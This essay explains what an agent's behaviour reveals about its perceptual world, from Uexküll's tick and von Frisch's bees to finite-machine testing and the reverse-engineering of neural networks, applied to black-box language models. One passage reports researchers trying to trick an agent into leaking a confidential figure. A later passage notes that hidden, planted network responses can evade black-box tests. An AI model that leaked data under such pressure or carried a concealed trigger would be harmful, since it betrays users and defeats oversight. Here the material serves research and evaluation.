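# Inferring what an agent perceives from its behaviour, and the limits of doing so for black-box AI systems

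## The idea of a subjective world and how it is read from behaviour

Inferring what an agent perceives from its behaviour means working out which features of the world an animal, a person or a machine detects and acts on, when the observer can see only what reaches the agent and what it does. Biologists have this problem with every animal they study, since no animal can describe what it senses. People who use or test language models, which are artificial intelligence programs that produce text in reply to text, now have it too, because the companies that sell the leading models mostly keep the inner workings private. In both cases, the evidence is a list of situations and the agent's response to each. Any account of what the agent perceives goes beyond that list and relies on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

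The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) gave the problem its classic form. He used *Umwelt*, the ordinary German word for environment, to mean an agent's subjective world, which consists of the features of its surroundings that it can sense and act on. His main example was a tick, which he describes in the opening pages of *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (2010), the English translation of his 1934 book.

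### The tick and her three cues

The animal is a mated female, one or two millimetres long and without eyes. She has climbed to the tip of a twig, and she waits there for a mammal to pass underneath. Uexküll breaks what follows into three steps:

- The skin glands of mammals give off butyric acid, which smells of rancid butter. When the odour reaches the tick, she lets go of the twig and falls.
- If she lands on a mammal, she strikes hair. The touch of hair sets her running about.
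- Running brings her to a bare patch, where she meets the warmth of the skin. Warmth sets her boring, and she pumps herself full of blood.

Many retellings give bare skin as the third cue (a cue is the particular feature of an input that drives a response). In Uexküll's sequence the third cue is warmth, which the tick finds at a bare patch. A few pages earlier he tells the story slightly differently. In that version, the tick uses warmth to detect whether it has hit its target, climbs back up if it has landed on something cold, and uses touch to find a hairless spot. Both versions use the same three cues.

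In both, each action puts the tick where the next cue can reach her. Falling produces the collision with hair, and running produces the contact with warm skin. She can complete the sequence without a picture of a mammal, though she may still have one. *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals* (Ziemke and Sharkey, 2001) suggests that the mammal may exist for the tick only as a succession of separate objects, each with its own meaning. Von Uexküll allowed for the opposite view, because the tick's three reflexes share one perception organ, which could join smell, touch and warmth into a single prey. Her behaviour can't settle the question, since she would fall, run and bore in the same order either way.

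### Merkwelt, Wirkwelt and the functional circle

Uexküll divides the Umwelt into the *Merkwelt*, or perception world, which contains everything an agent perceives, and the *Wirkwelt*, or effect world, which contains everything it brings about by acting. The functional circle joins them. A property of an object stimulates the agent's sense organs, the nervous system turns the stimulus into an impulse to act, and the agent acts on another property of the same object. Because both properties belong to one object, the action changes what the agent senses next. Usually the action removes the cue that prompted it, or as Uexküll puts it, "The effect mark extinguishes the perception mark." For the tick, touch replaces smell, and warmth then replaces touch. A paramecium, a single-celled organism with only one functional circle, bumps into an obstacle, backs off, turns and swims on, and the obstacle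 is no longer in its Umwelt.

An observer can identify each closed circle because it shows up as a piece of behaviour with a recognisable trigger. But the observer cannot tell that the agent senses a feature if sensing it changes nothing the agent does.

Uexküll also warns that the "surroundings" from which an animal's Umwelt is cut are nothing but our own human environment. A biologist who lists the properties of a mammal that might matter to a tick does so from a human point of view.

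### The snail and the tapping stick

One of the book's experiments concerns time. The experimenter clamps a Roman snail by its shell and sets it on a rubber ball floating in water, so that the ball slides beneath the snail as it crawls and the snail stays in place. If the experimenter puts a small stick at its foot, the snail crawls onto it. If the stick taps the snail one to three times a second, the snail turns away, but at four or more taps a second it begins to crawl onto the stick again.

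The snail treats the fast-tapping stick as it treats a still one, so Uexküll reasons that the stick must be at rest in the snail's world. He concludes that the snail divides time into three or four "moments" a second, where a moment is the shortest stretch within which an animal registers no change. He puts the human moment at one-eighteenth of a second. Movement in general should therefore look much faster to the snail than to us, and its own crawling should not seem slow to it.

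The snail responds differently to three taps a second and to four, so it registers some difference between them. Biologists and psychologists call this *discrimination*. The rest of Uexküll's argument relies on the snail responding the same way to a still stick and to one tapping fast, but similar responses are weaker evidence of what an animal perceives than different ones. A snail might feel every tap at five a second and crawl on regardless, perhaps because its withdrawal reflex needs time to recover, or because only slow knocks are worth avoiding. Even if the snail does feel fast taps as one continuous touch, the experiment concerns only touch on the foot, while Uexküll's conclusion covers everything that moves.

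An experiment with fish, described a page earlier in the same book, partly closes this gap. The researcher trained the fish to snap at food when a grey disc turned behind it. When a disc with black and white sectors turned slowly instead, any fish that approached the food got a light blow. As the sectored disc sped up, the fish became less certain, and once the sectors followed one another less than a fiftieth of a second apart, they treated the disc as grey. A fish that could still see black and white had a good reason to stay back, so a fish's approach is stronger evidence of what it saw than the snail's indifference is.

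Discrimination has its own trap, and Uexküll describes a case of it. Earthworms drag leaves into their burrows by the tip, which lets the leaf roll up, and pine needles by the base, which keeps the pair from catching. Darwin had pointed out that they handle each according to its form, and the natural conclusion was that worms perceive shape. Later experimenters offered the worms small sticks coated in gelatin, which the worms pulled in by either end. When the experimenters dusted one end with powder from the tip of a dried cherry leaf and the other with powder from the stem, the worms told the ends apart as they would on a real leaf. They had been going by taste. On a real leaf taste and shape vary together, and no amount of watching worms with real leaves would have separated them. (Uexküll goes on to say that there was nothing to the idea of shape perception in worms. That is a stronger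 claim than the sticks support, since they show that taste is enough and not that shape could never do the same work.)

Uexküll also drew on evidence from interfering with an animal's body. He reported that when someone moves a beehive two metres while most of the bees are out, the returning bees gather in the air where the entrance used to be, and move to the hive only after about five minutes. Bees with their feelers cut off fly straight to the hive in its new position. The observer of a closed system cannot intervene inside it in this way.

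### What the tick's list left out

Uexküll claimed that of the hundreds of effects that come from a mammal's body, only three become stimuli for the tick. He argued that a poor world makes the tick's actions certain, and that certainty matters more to it than richness.

Biologists have since found that ticks respond to more than the three cues Uexküll listed. Haller's organ, a sensory structure on each front leg, responds to carbon dioxide and a range of host odours. In at least some species, it also detects the heat a warm body radiates, so the tick can sense a host before touching it. In Uexküll's account, the tick encountered warmth on landing. Many ticks reach a host by stretching out their front legs from a stem and catching hold of whatever brushes past, rather than by dropping.

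Uexküll missed two cues, the carbon dioxide in a dog's breath, which people cannot smell, and the dog's body heat, which they cannot feel from across a path. By his own account, the observer draws candidate cues from the human Umwelt, which includes neither. Both also reach the tick together with the butyric acid, so a naturalist watching ticks catch dogs cannot tell which of these cues the tick responds to.

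Uexküll's own description of the tick included more than three sensitivities, since she also uses her skin's general sensitivity to light to climb to her lookout. Young ticks ambush lizards, which have neither hair nor a mammal's warmth. The list of three covers one hunt by one adult female, but Uexküll treated it as her whole world. He made a similar jump when he concluded that ticks have no sense of taste because they will drink any liquid of the right temperature through an artificial membrane. The experiment shows that taste does not decide whether a tick drinks, but she might use it for something else.

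It is much easier to show that an agent responds to certain cues than to show that it responds only to those. One good experiment can show that an agent responds to a cue, but ruling out all others would require varying everything else, including features nobody has thought of. Mistaking a partial list for a complete one also leads to further errors. Uexküll explained why ticks need only three cues, but they need more than three.

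### The same problem with AI systems

A *black box* is a system whose inputs and outputs are visible to an observer but whose internal workings are not. Whether a system is a black box depends on the observer, so the same language model can be a black box to a customer but not to the engineers who built it.

A *policy* is the rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for each history of inputs. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), a paper on using language models to simulate software environments, writes the history up to step $t$ as

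$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where each $o$ is an observation and each $a$ an action, and the agent chooses its next action from that history. In the usual notation the policy is then $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$. The true state of the environment does not appear in it. Deleting a file, to take the paper's example, can change the state of a computer without producing any informative output, and an agent in that position has only its memory of the command to go on. The history therefore sets a ceiling on what an agent can respond to, much as the tick's sense organs do.

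*Activations* are the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens, converts each into a long list of numbers, transforms those lists through many layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its activations are the closest thing it has to the nerve signals a physiologist would record.

Someone who uses a commercial model from outside sees rather little of this. She sees her own message and the reply. Often she does not see the whole input, because the company may add standing instructions of its own, and because the *harness*, the software around the model, selects what goes in, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. She sees the policy one sample at a time. She can put the same question fifty times and estimate how often each answer comes up, and some services also report probabilities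 for the likeliest next tokens, but she learns nothing directly about histories she has not tried. The activations stay on the company's machines. (Some developers publish the numerical parameters of their models, and anyone who runs such a model on their own hardware can read its activations.)

Unlike Uexküll, a researcher studying a black-box AI system can run thousands of trials in an afternoon and control every word she sends it. But she cannot remove one of its senses to see how its behaviour changes, as he could by cutting off an animal's feeler.

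### Can a machine have an Umwelt?

Uexküll would have objected to applying any of this to machines. Early in the book he stages an argument between a physiologist and a biologist about the tick. The physiologist calls it a machine because he finds in it only receptors, nerves and muscles that pass excitation along. The biologist, who speaks for Uexküll, answers that living cells pass on stimuli, and that a stimulus exists only for a subject that notices it. As evidence he compares a muscle with the clapper of a bell. A muscle responds to every kind of interference by contracting, whereas a clapper works as a clapper only when something swings it and reacts to heat or acid like any other piece of metal.

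This argument is weak. A smoke alarm makes the same sound in response to smoke, steam and its test button, and few people would say it has a point of view. Ziemke and Sharkey collect stronger arguments from Uexküll's other writings. An animal grows outward from a single cell, while a watchmaker has to make the parts before assembling them. An animal can also repair itself because it contains its own rule of functioning, whereas a machine's rules come from its designers and only people can change them.

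The last of these points holds up least well today. Ziemke and Sharkey observe that by 2001 roboticists were building machines that acquired their responses to signals through learning or simulated evolution, and that the builders often could not make sense of those responses. Today's language models also fit that description, since their behaviour comes mostly from training and not from rules that someone wrote. This does not affect the points about growth and self-repair, but a further argument would be needed to show that those are relevant to perception.

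Uexküll's ideas reached robotics. In the later 1980s, Rodney Brooks and his group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built robots that tied sensing directly to movement, without a central model of the world for a program to reason over. Ziemke and Sharkey list Brooks's papers of 1986 and 1991 among the work that treated Uexküll as relevant to machines. According to *Does a robot have an Umwelt?* (Emmeche, 2001), this line of work concluded that a robot lives in a perceived world that may differ greatly from the one its builder sees. In Uexküll's vocabulary, each kind of robot has its own Merkwelt. This matters in practice to engineers, because where a builder sees a chair, the robot may detect only a change in the reading of a distance sensor.

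Emmeche then asks whether a robot has an Umwelt in the full sense. The case in favour, as he sets it out, goes roughly like this:

1. An Umwelt, an experienced world, requires nothing more than a certain loop of information between sensors and motors, the functional circle.
2. Simple robots have such a loop. One was Elmer, a mechanical tortoise that the physiologist W. Grey Walter described in 1950. With one light sensor, one touch sensor and two motors, it explored a room, steered round obstacles and returned to its hutch to recharge.
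3. So robots have Umwelten, and there is something it feels like to be one.

Emmeche challenges the first premise. A flywheel governor, the spinning device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, also has a loop of this kind, and it seems absurd to say that a governor has an experienced world. A supporter of robot Umwelten can answer that this merely restates the intuition in dispute. Emmeche concedes that this objection is fair "in a sense", but he does not accept that only outwardly observable criteria may count.

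Emmeche's argument about evidence is stronger. People infer that a dog has experience by analogy with themselves, and biology supports the analogy because dog and human brains evolved from the same ancestral organ. No such shared origin supports the inference from a robot's behaviour. Emmeche concludes that, by these arguments, we would not be justified in ascribing an Umwelt even to a robot that behaved like a fully autonomous agent. He leaves open the possibility that some artificial system, made of suitable materials and organised in the right way, might have one.

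He also proposes, more boldly, that higher animals need an experienced world to be fully autonomous and move gracefully. He concedes that this thesis may be impossible to verify, and it is hard to see what would count against it. If someone built a robot that moved as well as a swallow, a defender of the thesis could say that the robot has an Umwelt too.

### Two readings of the word

The governor shows where the two sides disagree. On the *experiential* reading, an Umwelt is an experienced world, and if a theory implies that a governor has one, that is a reason to reject the theory. On the *functional* reading, an Umwelt is the set of differences in an agent's surroundings that affect what the agent does. A governor then has an Umwelt with a single feature, the speed of the engine, which is no objection to the theory.

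Von Uexküll's writings support both the experiential and the functional reading of "Umwelt". An older English version of the same book, *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men* (1934), speaks of the "phenomenal world or the self-world of the animal", which is plainly experiential. Emmeche also defines the term as experiential and denies that it reduces to anything functional. Ziemke (2002), in *On the epigenesis of meaning in robots and organisms*, writes of an "experiential Umwelt" when he asks what a robot that learned as a child does might develop, and the adjective would be redundant if "Umwelt" already implied experience. In his work with the tick, however, von Uexküll sets aside how butyric acid smells or tastes to her and records only that it makes a difference to her.

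Behaviour is direct evidence about an Umwelt in the functional sense, but at best indirect evidence about one in the experiential sense. Emmeche similarly says that research on bat sonar gives an indirect, functional picture of the bat's Umwelt but gives nobody access to it. From here on, "Umwelt" has its functional sense unless the experiential sense is named. The functional sense can also be given an exact mathematical form. What a machine's own statements might reveal about experience is a separate question with its own evidence.

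In the functional sense, the idea of a subjective world can in principle be applied to language models without special difficulty. A language-model agent's Merkwelt consists of the differences in its input that change its output, and its Wirkwelt consists of the text it writes, the files it edits and the commands it runs. In *Situating AI Agents in their World*, Bentley, Lim and Ishikawa (2025) propose building groups of agents in which each sees only its own "aspect" of a shared environment, a notion they liken to Umwelt. In their demonstration, the environment is a confidential document about an invented pandemic, which one set of agents rewrites for five audiences, from heads of state to the general public. The researchers then tried to trick the agent for the general public into revealing the mortality rate, for instance by claiming that the figure had been declassified. Over repeated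 trials, their system leaked nothing, while a comparison system in which all the agents read one group chat leaked up to 83% of the time.

The zero is not very surprising, since an agent can hardly disclose a figure that was never in its input. But the design reverses Uexküll's problem, because Bentley and colleagues set the outer limit of each agent's Umwelt themselves and so already know it. Inside that limit, they are in the same position as anyone else. The public's agent receives a whole document, and they would still have to test which differences in it the model registers.

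## What behaviour can determine in principle

To determine how much of an agent's Umwelt its behaviour reveals, we first need an exact definition of Umwelt in the functional sense. Ay and Löhr (2015), in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, give one by expressing von Uexküll's functional circle mathematically. In their model, the world is in some state $w$ at each step. The agent's sensors produce a reading whose probability depends on $w$. The agent then updates its memory and acts, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action.

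Suppose the world starts in state $w$ and the agent works through a fixed list of actions $a = (a_1, a_2, \ldots)$, whatever its sensors read. Its readings then follow some probability distribution, $P^a(w)$. Ay and Löhr put two world states in the same class when no list of actions would make those distributions differ:

$$w \sim w' \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P^a(w) = P^a(w') \ \text{ for every list of actions } a.$$

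The agent's Umwelt is then the set of distinctions it can draw between these classes.

Because the definition refers to "every list of actions", it covers whatever the agent could find out with its sensors and actions, regardless of its actual policy. For example, two closed boxes, one with food in it, may look and smell exactly alike to a rat. If the rat can open boxes, its readings after opening them will differ, so the two situations fall into different classes even if this rat never opens anything.

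### A world with five states

Ay and Löhr illustrate the definition with an agent that has only one action, so it can only watch. Its sensor reads 0 or 1.

| World state | Sensor reading | Next world state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 2 or 3, equally likely |
| 2 | always 0 | 4 |
| 3 | always 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 4 |
| 5 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 5 |

If the world starts in state 4 or 5, the agent's readings are an endless series of fair coin flips. If it starts in state 1, the first reading is a coin flip. The world then moves at random to state 2 or 3, which makes the second reading a coin flip too, and it is in state 4 from the third reading on. So states 1, 4 and 5 all give the agent the same stream. If the world starts in state 2, the first reading is always 0, and if it starts in state 3, the first reading is always 1. The agent's own partition of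 the world is therefore {1,4,5}, {2}, {3}.

Someone who knew how this world works would separate state 1 from state 4, because the world is about to enter state 2 or 3 from state 1 but can never reach either from state 4. If all the states in a class must have the same chances of moving into each of the other classes, state 1 needs its own class, and the partition becomes {1}, {2}, {3}, {4,5}. States 4 and 5 can stay together because the world never leaves that pair once it enters. Ay and Löhr prove that a partition that respects the world's dynamics in this way is at least as fine as the agent's own.

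They choose the coarser partition as the Umwelt because the agent could never learn from its readings that it needs the finer one. The agent could suppose that state 1 behaves just like state 4, and all its predictions would still be right. Such a substitute world always exists under certain continuity conditions, which every finite world meets. The true world and the substitute are *observationally equivalent*, meaning that they yield the same predicted observations in every test considered. So an agent's model of its surroundings can predict perfectly and still be false about what lies behind the agent's readings, and the same can be true of a scientist's model of the agent.

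Ay and Löhr say they do not assume that any conscious experience lies behind the agent's distinctions. They also warn that if an agent has one sensor for warmth and another for light, their mathematics implies that it can distinguish "warm and bright" from everything else, even if nothing inside the agent combines the two readings. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether von Uexküll's tick combines smell, touch and warmth into the perception of a single prey animal.

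### An observer who sees only actions

Somebody studying a black box has less to go on than the agent in the five-state world, since she sees what the agent does and not what its sensors read. Take the simplest case, an agent without memory. Write $\beta(s \mid w)$ for the probability of reading $s$ in world state $w$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability of action $a$ after that reading. The observer can measure only the combination of the two:

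$$\gamma(a \mid w) = \sum_s \pi(a \mid s)\,\beta(s \mid w).$$

If two world states produce the same sensor readings with the same probabilities, the agent takes each action with the same probability in both. So if an agent's action probabilities differ between two states, its sensors must respond differently to them. Ay and Löhr note that the reverse doesn't hold, since a policy can assign the same action to different readings.

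A world with four states is enough to show this. Each place is either cold or warm, and either dark or bright. Agent A has a thermometer and a light sensor, while agent B has only a thermometer. Both move on when it is cold and stay when it is warm.

| World state | A's reading | B's reading | What both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold, dark | cold, dark | cold | move |
| cold, bright | cold, bright | cold | move |
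| warm, dark | warm, dark | warm | stay |
| warm, bright | warm, bright | warm | stay |

A's sensors distinguish all four states and B's distinguish only two, but the agents behave identically, so no number of further trials in these four conditions will tell them apart. A new goal, such as finding a plant that grows only in the light, can reveal the difference. A can leave dark places and stay in bright ones, while B must behave the same way in both because its readings are the same.

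Observed discriminations therefore give a lower bound on what an agent senses. A new test may show that the agent distinguishes between states it had treated alike, but it cannot undo a difference that earlier tests established, so the bound can only rise. We cannot tell from the bound how much more the agent senses. Von Uexküll's three cues for the tick, for example, were a lower bound on what it senses.

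What the observer learns from a new goal depends on how the goal reaches the agent. A tick's goals change with its internal condition, for example when it has fed. A language model usually gets its goal as part of its input, so its policy already separated dark from bright, and the observer hadn't tried the histories that reveal this. If the agent still treats dark and bright alike under the new goal, the observer has learned little, because the agent may not be pursuing that goal. Separating what an agent believes from what it wants is a further problem.

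The bound is harder to apply to agents with memory. An animal may behave differently in two places because of what happened on the way there, so the observer has to make sure it has the same history when it reaches each one. She also has to repeat the trials, because an agent that acts partly at random will behave differently across them even when nothing in the world has changed.

### Experiments on finite machines

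In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore answered whether an experimenter can ever know that she has finished testing a simple machine. Each machine has a finite number of internal states. Its current state determines its output, and each input moves it to a next state. The experimenter chooses the inputs and reads the outputs, but she cannot open the machine. Two internal states are equivalent to her if every sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. This is Ay and Löhr's relation applied to an experimenter probing a machine instead of an agent probing the world.

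Moore showed that no finite experiment can identify a machine if the experimenter knows nothing about it in advance. If she tries a thousand inputs, a larger machine could produce the same outputs while counting the inputs, then behave differently on the next one. Such a machine exists for any number of inputs, however carefully she chooses them.

An experimenter who knows that a machine has at most $n$ states, and can return it to its starting state, can work out how it will respond to any future inputs by trying every sequence of fewer than $2n$ inputs. This is enough because any two machines with at most $n$ states each that behave differently will give different outputs on some sequence of that length. To see why, suppose we pool the states of both machines and group them by their outputs. We then split any group whose members move into different groups after the same input, and repeat.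 Each round that splits a group adds at least one more, and there can't be more than $2n$ groups. Once a round splits nothing, no later round will, so the splitting ends in fewer than $2n$ rounds. Each round corresponds to one more input in the test.

This guarantee holds only in principle. For a machine with two possible inputs and up to 20 states, it requires trying every sequence of 39 inputs, of which there are about 550 billion. Choosing sequences more cleverly does not always avoid a long search. For example, a combination lock with 20 states might open only after one particular series of 19 binary inputs and return to its starting state after any mistake. Until the experimenter enters the right code, the lock behaves exactly like one that never opens, and there are 524,288 possible codes.

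Moore also found that an experimenter who has the machine's complete diagram may still be unable to work out which state it was in when she began. His example is a machine with four states that outputs 1 in state 4 and 0 in the other three.

| State | After input 0 | After input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | goes to 4 | goes to 3 |
| 2 | goes to 1 | goes to 3 |
| 3 | goes to 4 | goes to 4 |
| 4 | goes to 2 | goes to 2 |

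Any two of the machine's states can be told apart by some input sequence. But suppose the machine starts in state 1 and an experimenter has to work this out from its behaviour. Input 0 takes the machine to state 4 from both state 1 and state 3, and input 1 takes it to state 3 from both state 1 and state 2. Whichever input she tries first, she can no longer rule out one of the other starting states.

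The problem would disappear if the experimenter had two copies of the machine in the same starting state, because she could try one input on each. Experiments on animals face this problem all the time, since each trial changes the animal slightly. Experiments on language models mostly avoid it, because the experimenter can send the same conversation again and continue it differently, as long as the harness has not carried anything over from the earlier attempt.

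### Learning a machine by asking questions

In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin published an algorithm that can identify a machine with far fewer questions than exhaustive testing, provided a teacher checks the learner's guesses. The machine reads a string of letters and answers yes or no. The learner can ask for its answer to any string (a membership query). She can also propose a complete diagram of the machine and ask whether it is right (an equivalence query). If the diagram is wrong, the teacher supplies a string for which it gives the wrong answer.

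The learner keeps a list of strings that lead the machine to different states and a list of endings that distinguish those states. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* work through the example of a machine that reads the letters *a* and *b* and answers yes when the number of *b*'s is 3, 7, 11 and so on.

1. The machine answers no to the empty string, to *a* and to *b*. The learner has no reason to suppose more than one state, so she proposes a machine that always answers no. The teacher replies with *bbb*.
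2. She looks for the place in *bbb* where her diagram goes astray, and finds that the ending *bb* gets a yes after *b* but a no after nothing. So these are two different states. Her new diagram has two states and still always answers no, and the teacher gives her *bbb* again.
3. This time she separates *bb* from the other two, using the ending *b*. She then finds that *bbb* matches none of her three states, and adds a fourth.
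4. Her diagram is now a ring of four states in which each *b* moves the machine one place round. The teacher confirms it.

In the finished diagram, the letter *a* never changes the state, so the learner can conclude that the machine ignores *a* in strings of any length. She can conclude this only because the teacher confirmed the whole diagram.

The lecture notes prove that the algorithm needs at most $m$ equivalence queries and about $m^2(1+k) + m\log_2 n$ membership queries, where $m$ is the number of states in the machine's smallest diagram, $k$ is the number of letters in the alphabet and $n$ is the maximum length of a counterexample. With 20 states, two letters and counterexamples of up to 39 letters, that is about 1,300 membership queries, compared with 550 billion sequences for the exhaustive method.

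Most of the reduction in work comes from the teacher. Given a combination lock, the learner would propose that it never opens, and the teacher would give her the code. Someone observing a tick has no teacher to tell her whether her diagram of its behaviour is complete. If she knows a limit on the number of states, she can replace the equivalence query with exhaustive testing, but the number of tests is again exponential. Otherwise she can test the diagram on randomly chosen inputs. If it is wrong on more than 1% of such inputs, 300 tests have about a 95% chance of exposing the fault. Such tests take little effort and are often good enough, but they would almost certainly miss a response to one input in a billion, and their results apply only to the kind of inputs she sampled.

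### One behaviour, many mechanisms

Even a perfect diagram describes how the machine behaves, not how it is built. Angluin's algorithm returns the smallest machine that gives the right answers, so it would produce the same diagram for a black box with twice as many states, half of them redundant.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. Their machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and types the next line from it. It could reply sensibly to any human judge for an hour. Block argued that it still has no intelligence beyond what the programmers put into the list, so intelligence must involve more than the capacity to behave sensibly.

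Block's lookup table could not physically be built. If each word of a conversation had only ten sensible continuations, there would be $10^{100}$ conversations of a hundred words, while the observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. Block accepted this, but he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and a conceivable counterexample is enough for that. The table's size does matter when inferring what is inside an actual black box, because a known limit on size rules out the lookup table, just as it rules out Moore's machine that counts to a thousand.

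Block's argument also does not affect what behaviour can show about the functional Umwelt. If the table copies a person, any difference in the judge's messages that would change the person's replies would also change the table's. But the behaviour does not determine how the system gets from message to reply. Nor does it determine whether the system has a *world model*, a representation that predicts how the environment changes in response to actions. Under suitable assumptions, an observer can recover predictions about the environment from an agent's choices, but a table that made the same choices would yield the same predictions even though no part of it computes them.

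Neuroscience offers a more realistic example. The pyloric circuit is a small group of neurons that drives stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters. It produces a three-phase rhythm in which three types of neuron fire bursts in turn (*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic*). In *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, varying the strengths of the connections and the properties of the cells. They found that widely different settings could produce almost indistinguishable rhythms.

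Later modelling gives an idea of how wide the spread can be. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a collection of model pyloric circuits whose neurons all start and stop firing in the same order and with similar timing. Seven of the 15 parameters nevertheless ranged over more than 94% of the values the model allowed. The rhythm left nearly half of the settings almost unconstrained, at least when one takes each of them singly. (The collection was too small to show whether the parameters constrain one another in combination.)

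*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that many circuits must produce each rhythm because a circuit has many more adjustable parameters than its rhythm has independent features. But circuits that behave the same when left alone may respond differently when disturbed, so whether two circuits are observationally equivalent depends on which tests are used. For instance, injecting current into one neuron of an oscillating network can shift the timing of the bursts in a way that reveals how strongly the neurons are connected.

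### Recovering a network from its answers

The opposite result holds for some artificial neural networks. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) proves that an observer can often recover the inner structure of a ReLU network just by choosing inputs and reading outputs. Each unit in such a network adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it isn't. This last operation is called ReLU, for "rectified linear unit".

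A network with a single unit shows what makes the recovery possible, and also where it stops. Take

$$f(x) = 3\max(0,\ 2x - 4).$$

Suppose a network with one hidden unit computes $3\max(0,\ 2x-4)$. Its output is zero until $x$ reaches 2 and rises with slope 6 after that. An observer who queries enough points will find both the crease and the slope, but she cannot tell whether the weights are 2 and 3 or 1 and 6, because $6\max(0,\ x-2)$ gives the same output everywhere. In general, the output of a network of such units stays the same if we multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, or if we reorder the units within a layer. Up to these two symmetries, the weights can be *identifiable*, which means that the data and the stated assumptions fix them uniquely.

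In a larger network every unit leaves a crease in the output where it switches on or off. With many inputs, the crease of a first-layer unit is a flat surface running right through the space of inputs. The crease of a unit in a deeper layer bends wherever it crosses that of an earlier unit. Rolnick and Körding's algorithm uses both facts:

1. It queries the network at points along a long line and closes in on the places where the slope changes.
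2. Around each of those places it finds more points on the same crease and fits a flat surface through them.
3. It checks whether the crease still lies on that surface far away. If so, the unit belongs to the first layer, and the equation of the surface gives its weights and bias, apart from scale and sign.
4. For a deeper unit, it follows the crease to where it crosses the creases of units it has already identified, and measures the bends. The size of a bend gives the weight between the two units, and the bends together also settle the signs left open in the previous step.

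The first layer is surprisingly cheap. With $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_i$ units in layer $i$, Rolnick and Körding expect the number of queries to grow in proportion to

$$n_{\text{in}}\,\Big(\sum_i n_i\Big)\log n_1.$$

The logarithm is the number of lines needed to cross every first-layer crease at least once. The sum appears because each line crosses a number of creases proportional to the number of units in the network, and fitting a surface at each crossing takes a number of queries proportional to $n_{\text{in}}$. For a network with the same number of units in every layer, the total grows only slightly faster than the number of parameters. The number of queries needed for deeper layers depends on how the creases cross, and in favourable cases it is also proportional to the number of parameters.

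In experiments, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks, to very high accuracy, though the algorithm sometimes missed a small fraction of the second-layer weights. Some of the networks had learned to recognise handwritten digits from 784 pixels, and others had memorised arbitrary labels for 1,000 random points. The networks were small, and in the first-layer tests every layer after the first was only ten units wide. In those tests, the algorithm stopped once it had found the desired number of units. The theorem does not require knowing the network's size, but this stopping rule does, and an outsider facing a real black box would not have that information.

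### Why the two results are compatible

Rolnick and Körding recover a network's weights from its behaviour, up to the symmetries, but they assume that the box contains a ReLU network. Their result is therefore compatible with Block's claim that behaviour never fixes the mechanism, which concerns every conceivable mechanism. For example, a program could store a list of all the regions between the creases, with the equation that holds in each one. It would match the network's output on every input without containing a single unit, and the algorithm would still report a full set of weights.

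This case differs from the pyloric circuit mainly in the data available. Prinz and colleagues compared rhythms, which a few timing measurements largely describe. Rolnick and Körding can query the network at any input and read the exact output, so they can keep querying until they have more equations than unknowns. They acknowledge that a designer can defeat the method by adding noise to the outputs. The method searches for creases by comparing slopes over very short distances, where a small error in the output causes a large error in the slope.

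The proof also requires that every layer connect fully to the next, that adjacent regions have different equations, and that the creases of connected units cross. If one unit is always off whenever another is on, their creases may never meet, and a small change to the weight between them has no effect on the output, so no query can measure that weight. Like agent A's light sensor before the new goal, the weight is present but doesn't influence behaviour, though in this case no new input will ever change that.

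Large language models are far from meeting these conditions. Their inputs are discrete tokens rather than continuous values, their layers do more than compute weighted sums and set negative values to zero, and customers usually receive sampled text instead of exact numbers. Even for ReLU networks, *Reverse Engineering Deep ReLU Networks An Optimization-based Algorithm* (2023) lists scale and complex architectures as limitations of Rolnick and Körding's method. So the result shows that being a neural network doesn't by itself make a system opaque, but it doesn't provide a way to recover a commercial model's weights.

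Another gap matters for perception in particular. A deep unit can have a crease that closes on itself, like a small bubble in input space, so that the network responds in a special way only inside it. Rolnick and Körding note that randomly chosen lines may have trouble finding such a crease, and they set the case aside as relatively rare. It may well be rare in networks that nobody has tampered with, but the person who trains a network can also put a hidden response there on purpose. Computer scientists have proved, on standard cryptographic assumptions, that no feasible black-box test can detect certain planted sensitivities.

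## Measuring which differences an agent can detect

Testing whether an agent can detect one difference, chosen in advance, is easier than finding every difference it is sensitive to, which no black-box test can do. The experimenter gives the agent a reason to respond to the chosen difference, removes everything else that could guide its choice, and counts how often it makes each choice.

### Von Frisch's bees

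By 1910 naturalists had good reason to suspect that honeybees see colours, because bees that had found honey on a card of one colour went back to that colour and passed over others. But coloured cards also differ in brightness, so a bee that saw only shades of grey could have made the same choices. Giurfa, Giurfa de Brito and colleagues (2021) point out in *Charles Henry Turner and the cognitive behavior of bees* that none of the early experimenters had ruled this out.

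The Austrian zoologist Karl von Frisch ruled it out in 1914. Hempel de Ibarra, Vorobyev and Menzel (2014), in *Mechanisms, functions and ecology of colour vision in the honeybee*, describe his method:

1. He put sugar solution on a coloured card, and bees learned to come to that card for food.
2. He set the card among grey ones, at first in 30 shades and later in 15. A bee that saw only brightness would find at least one grey that matched the colour, and would mix the two up.
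3. For the transfer test he took the sugar away, so that the bees had to rely on what they had learned. They still chose the colour.

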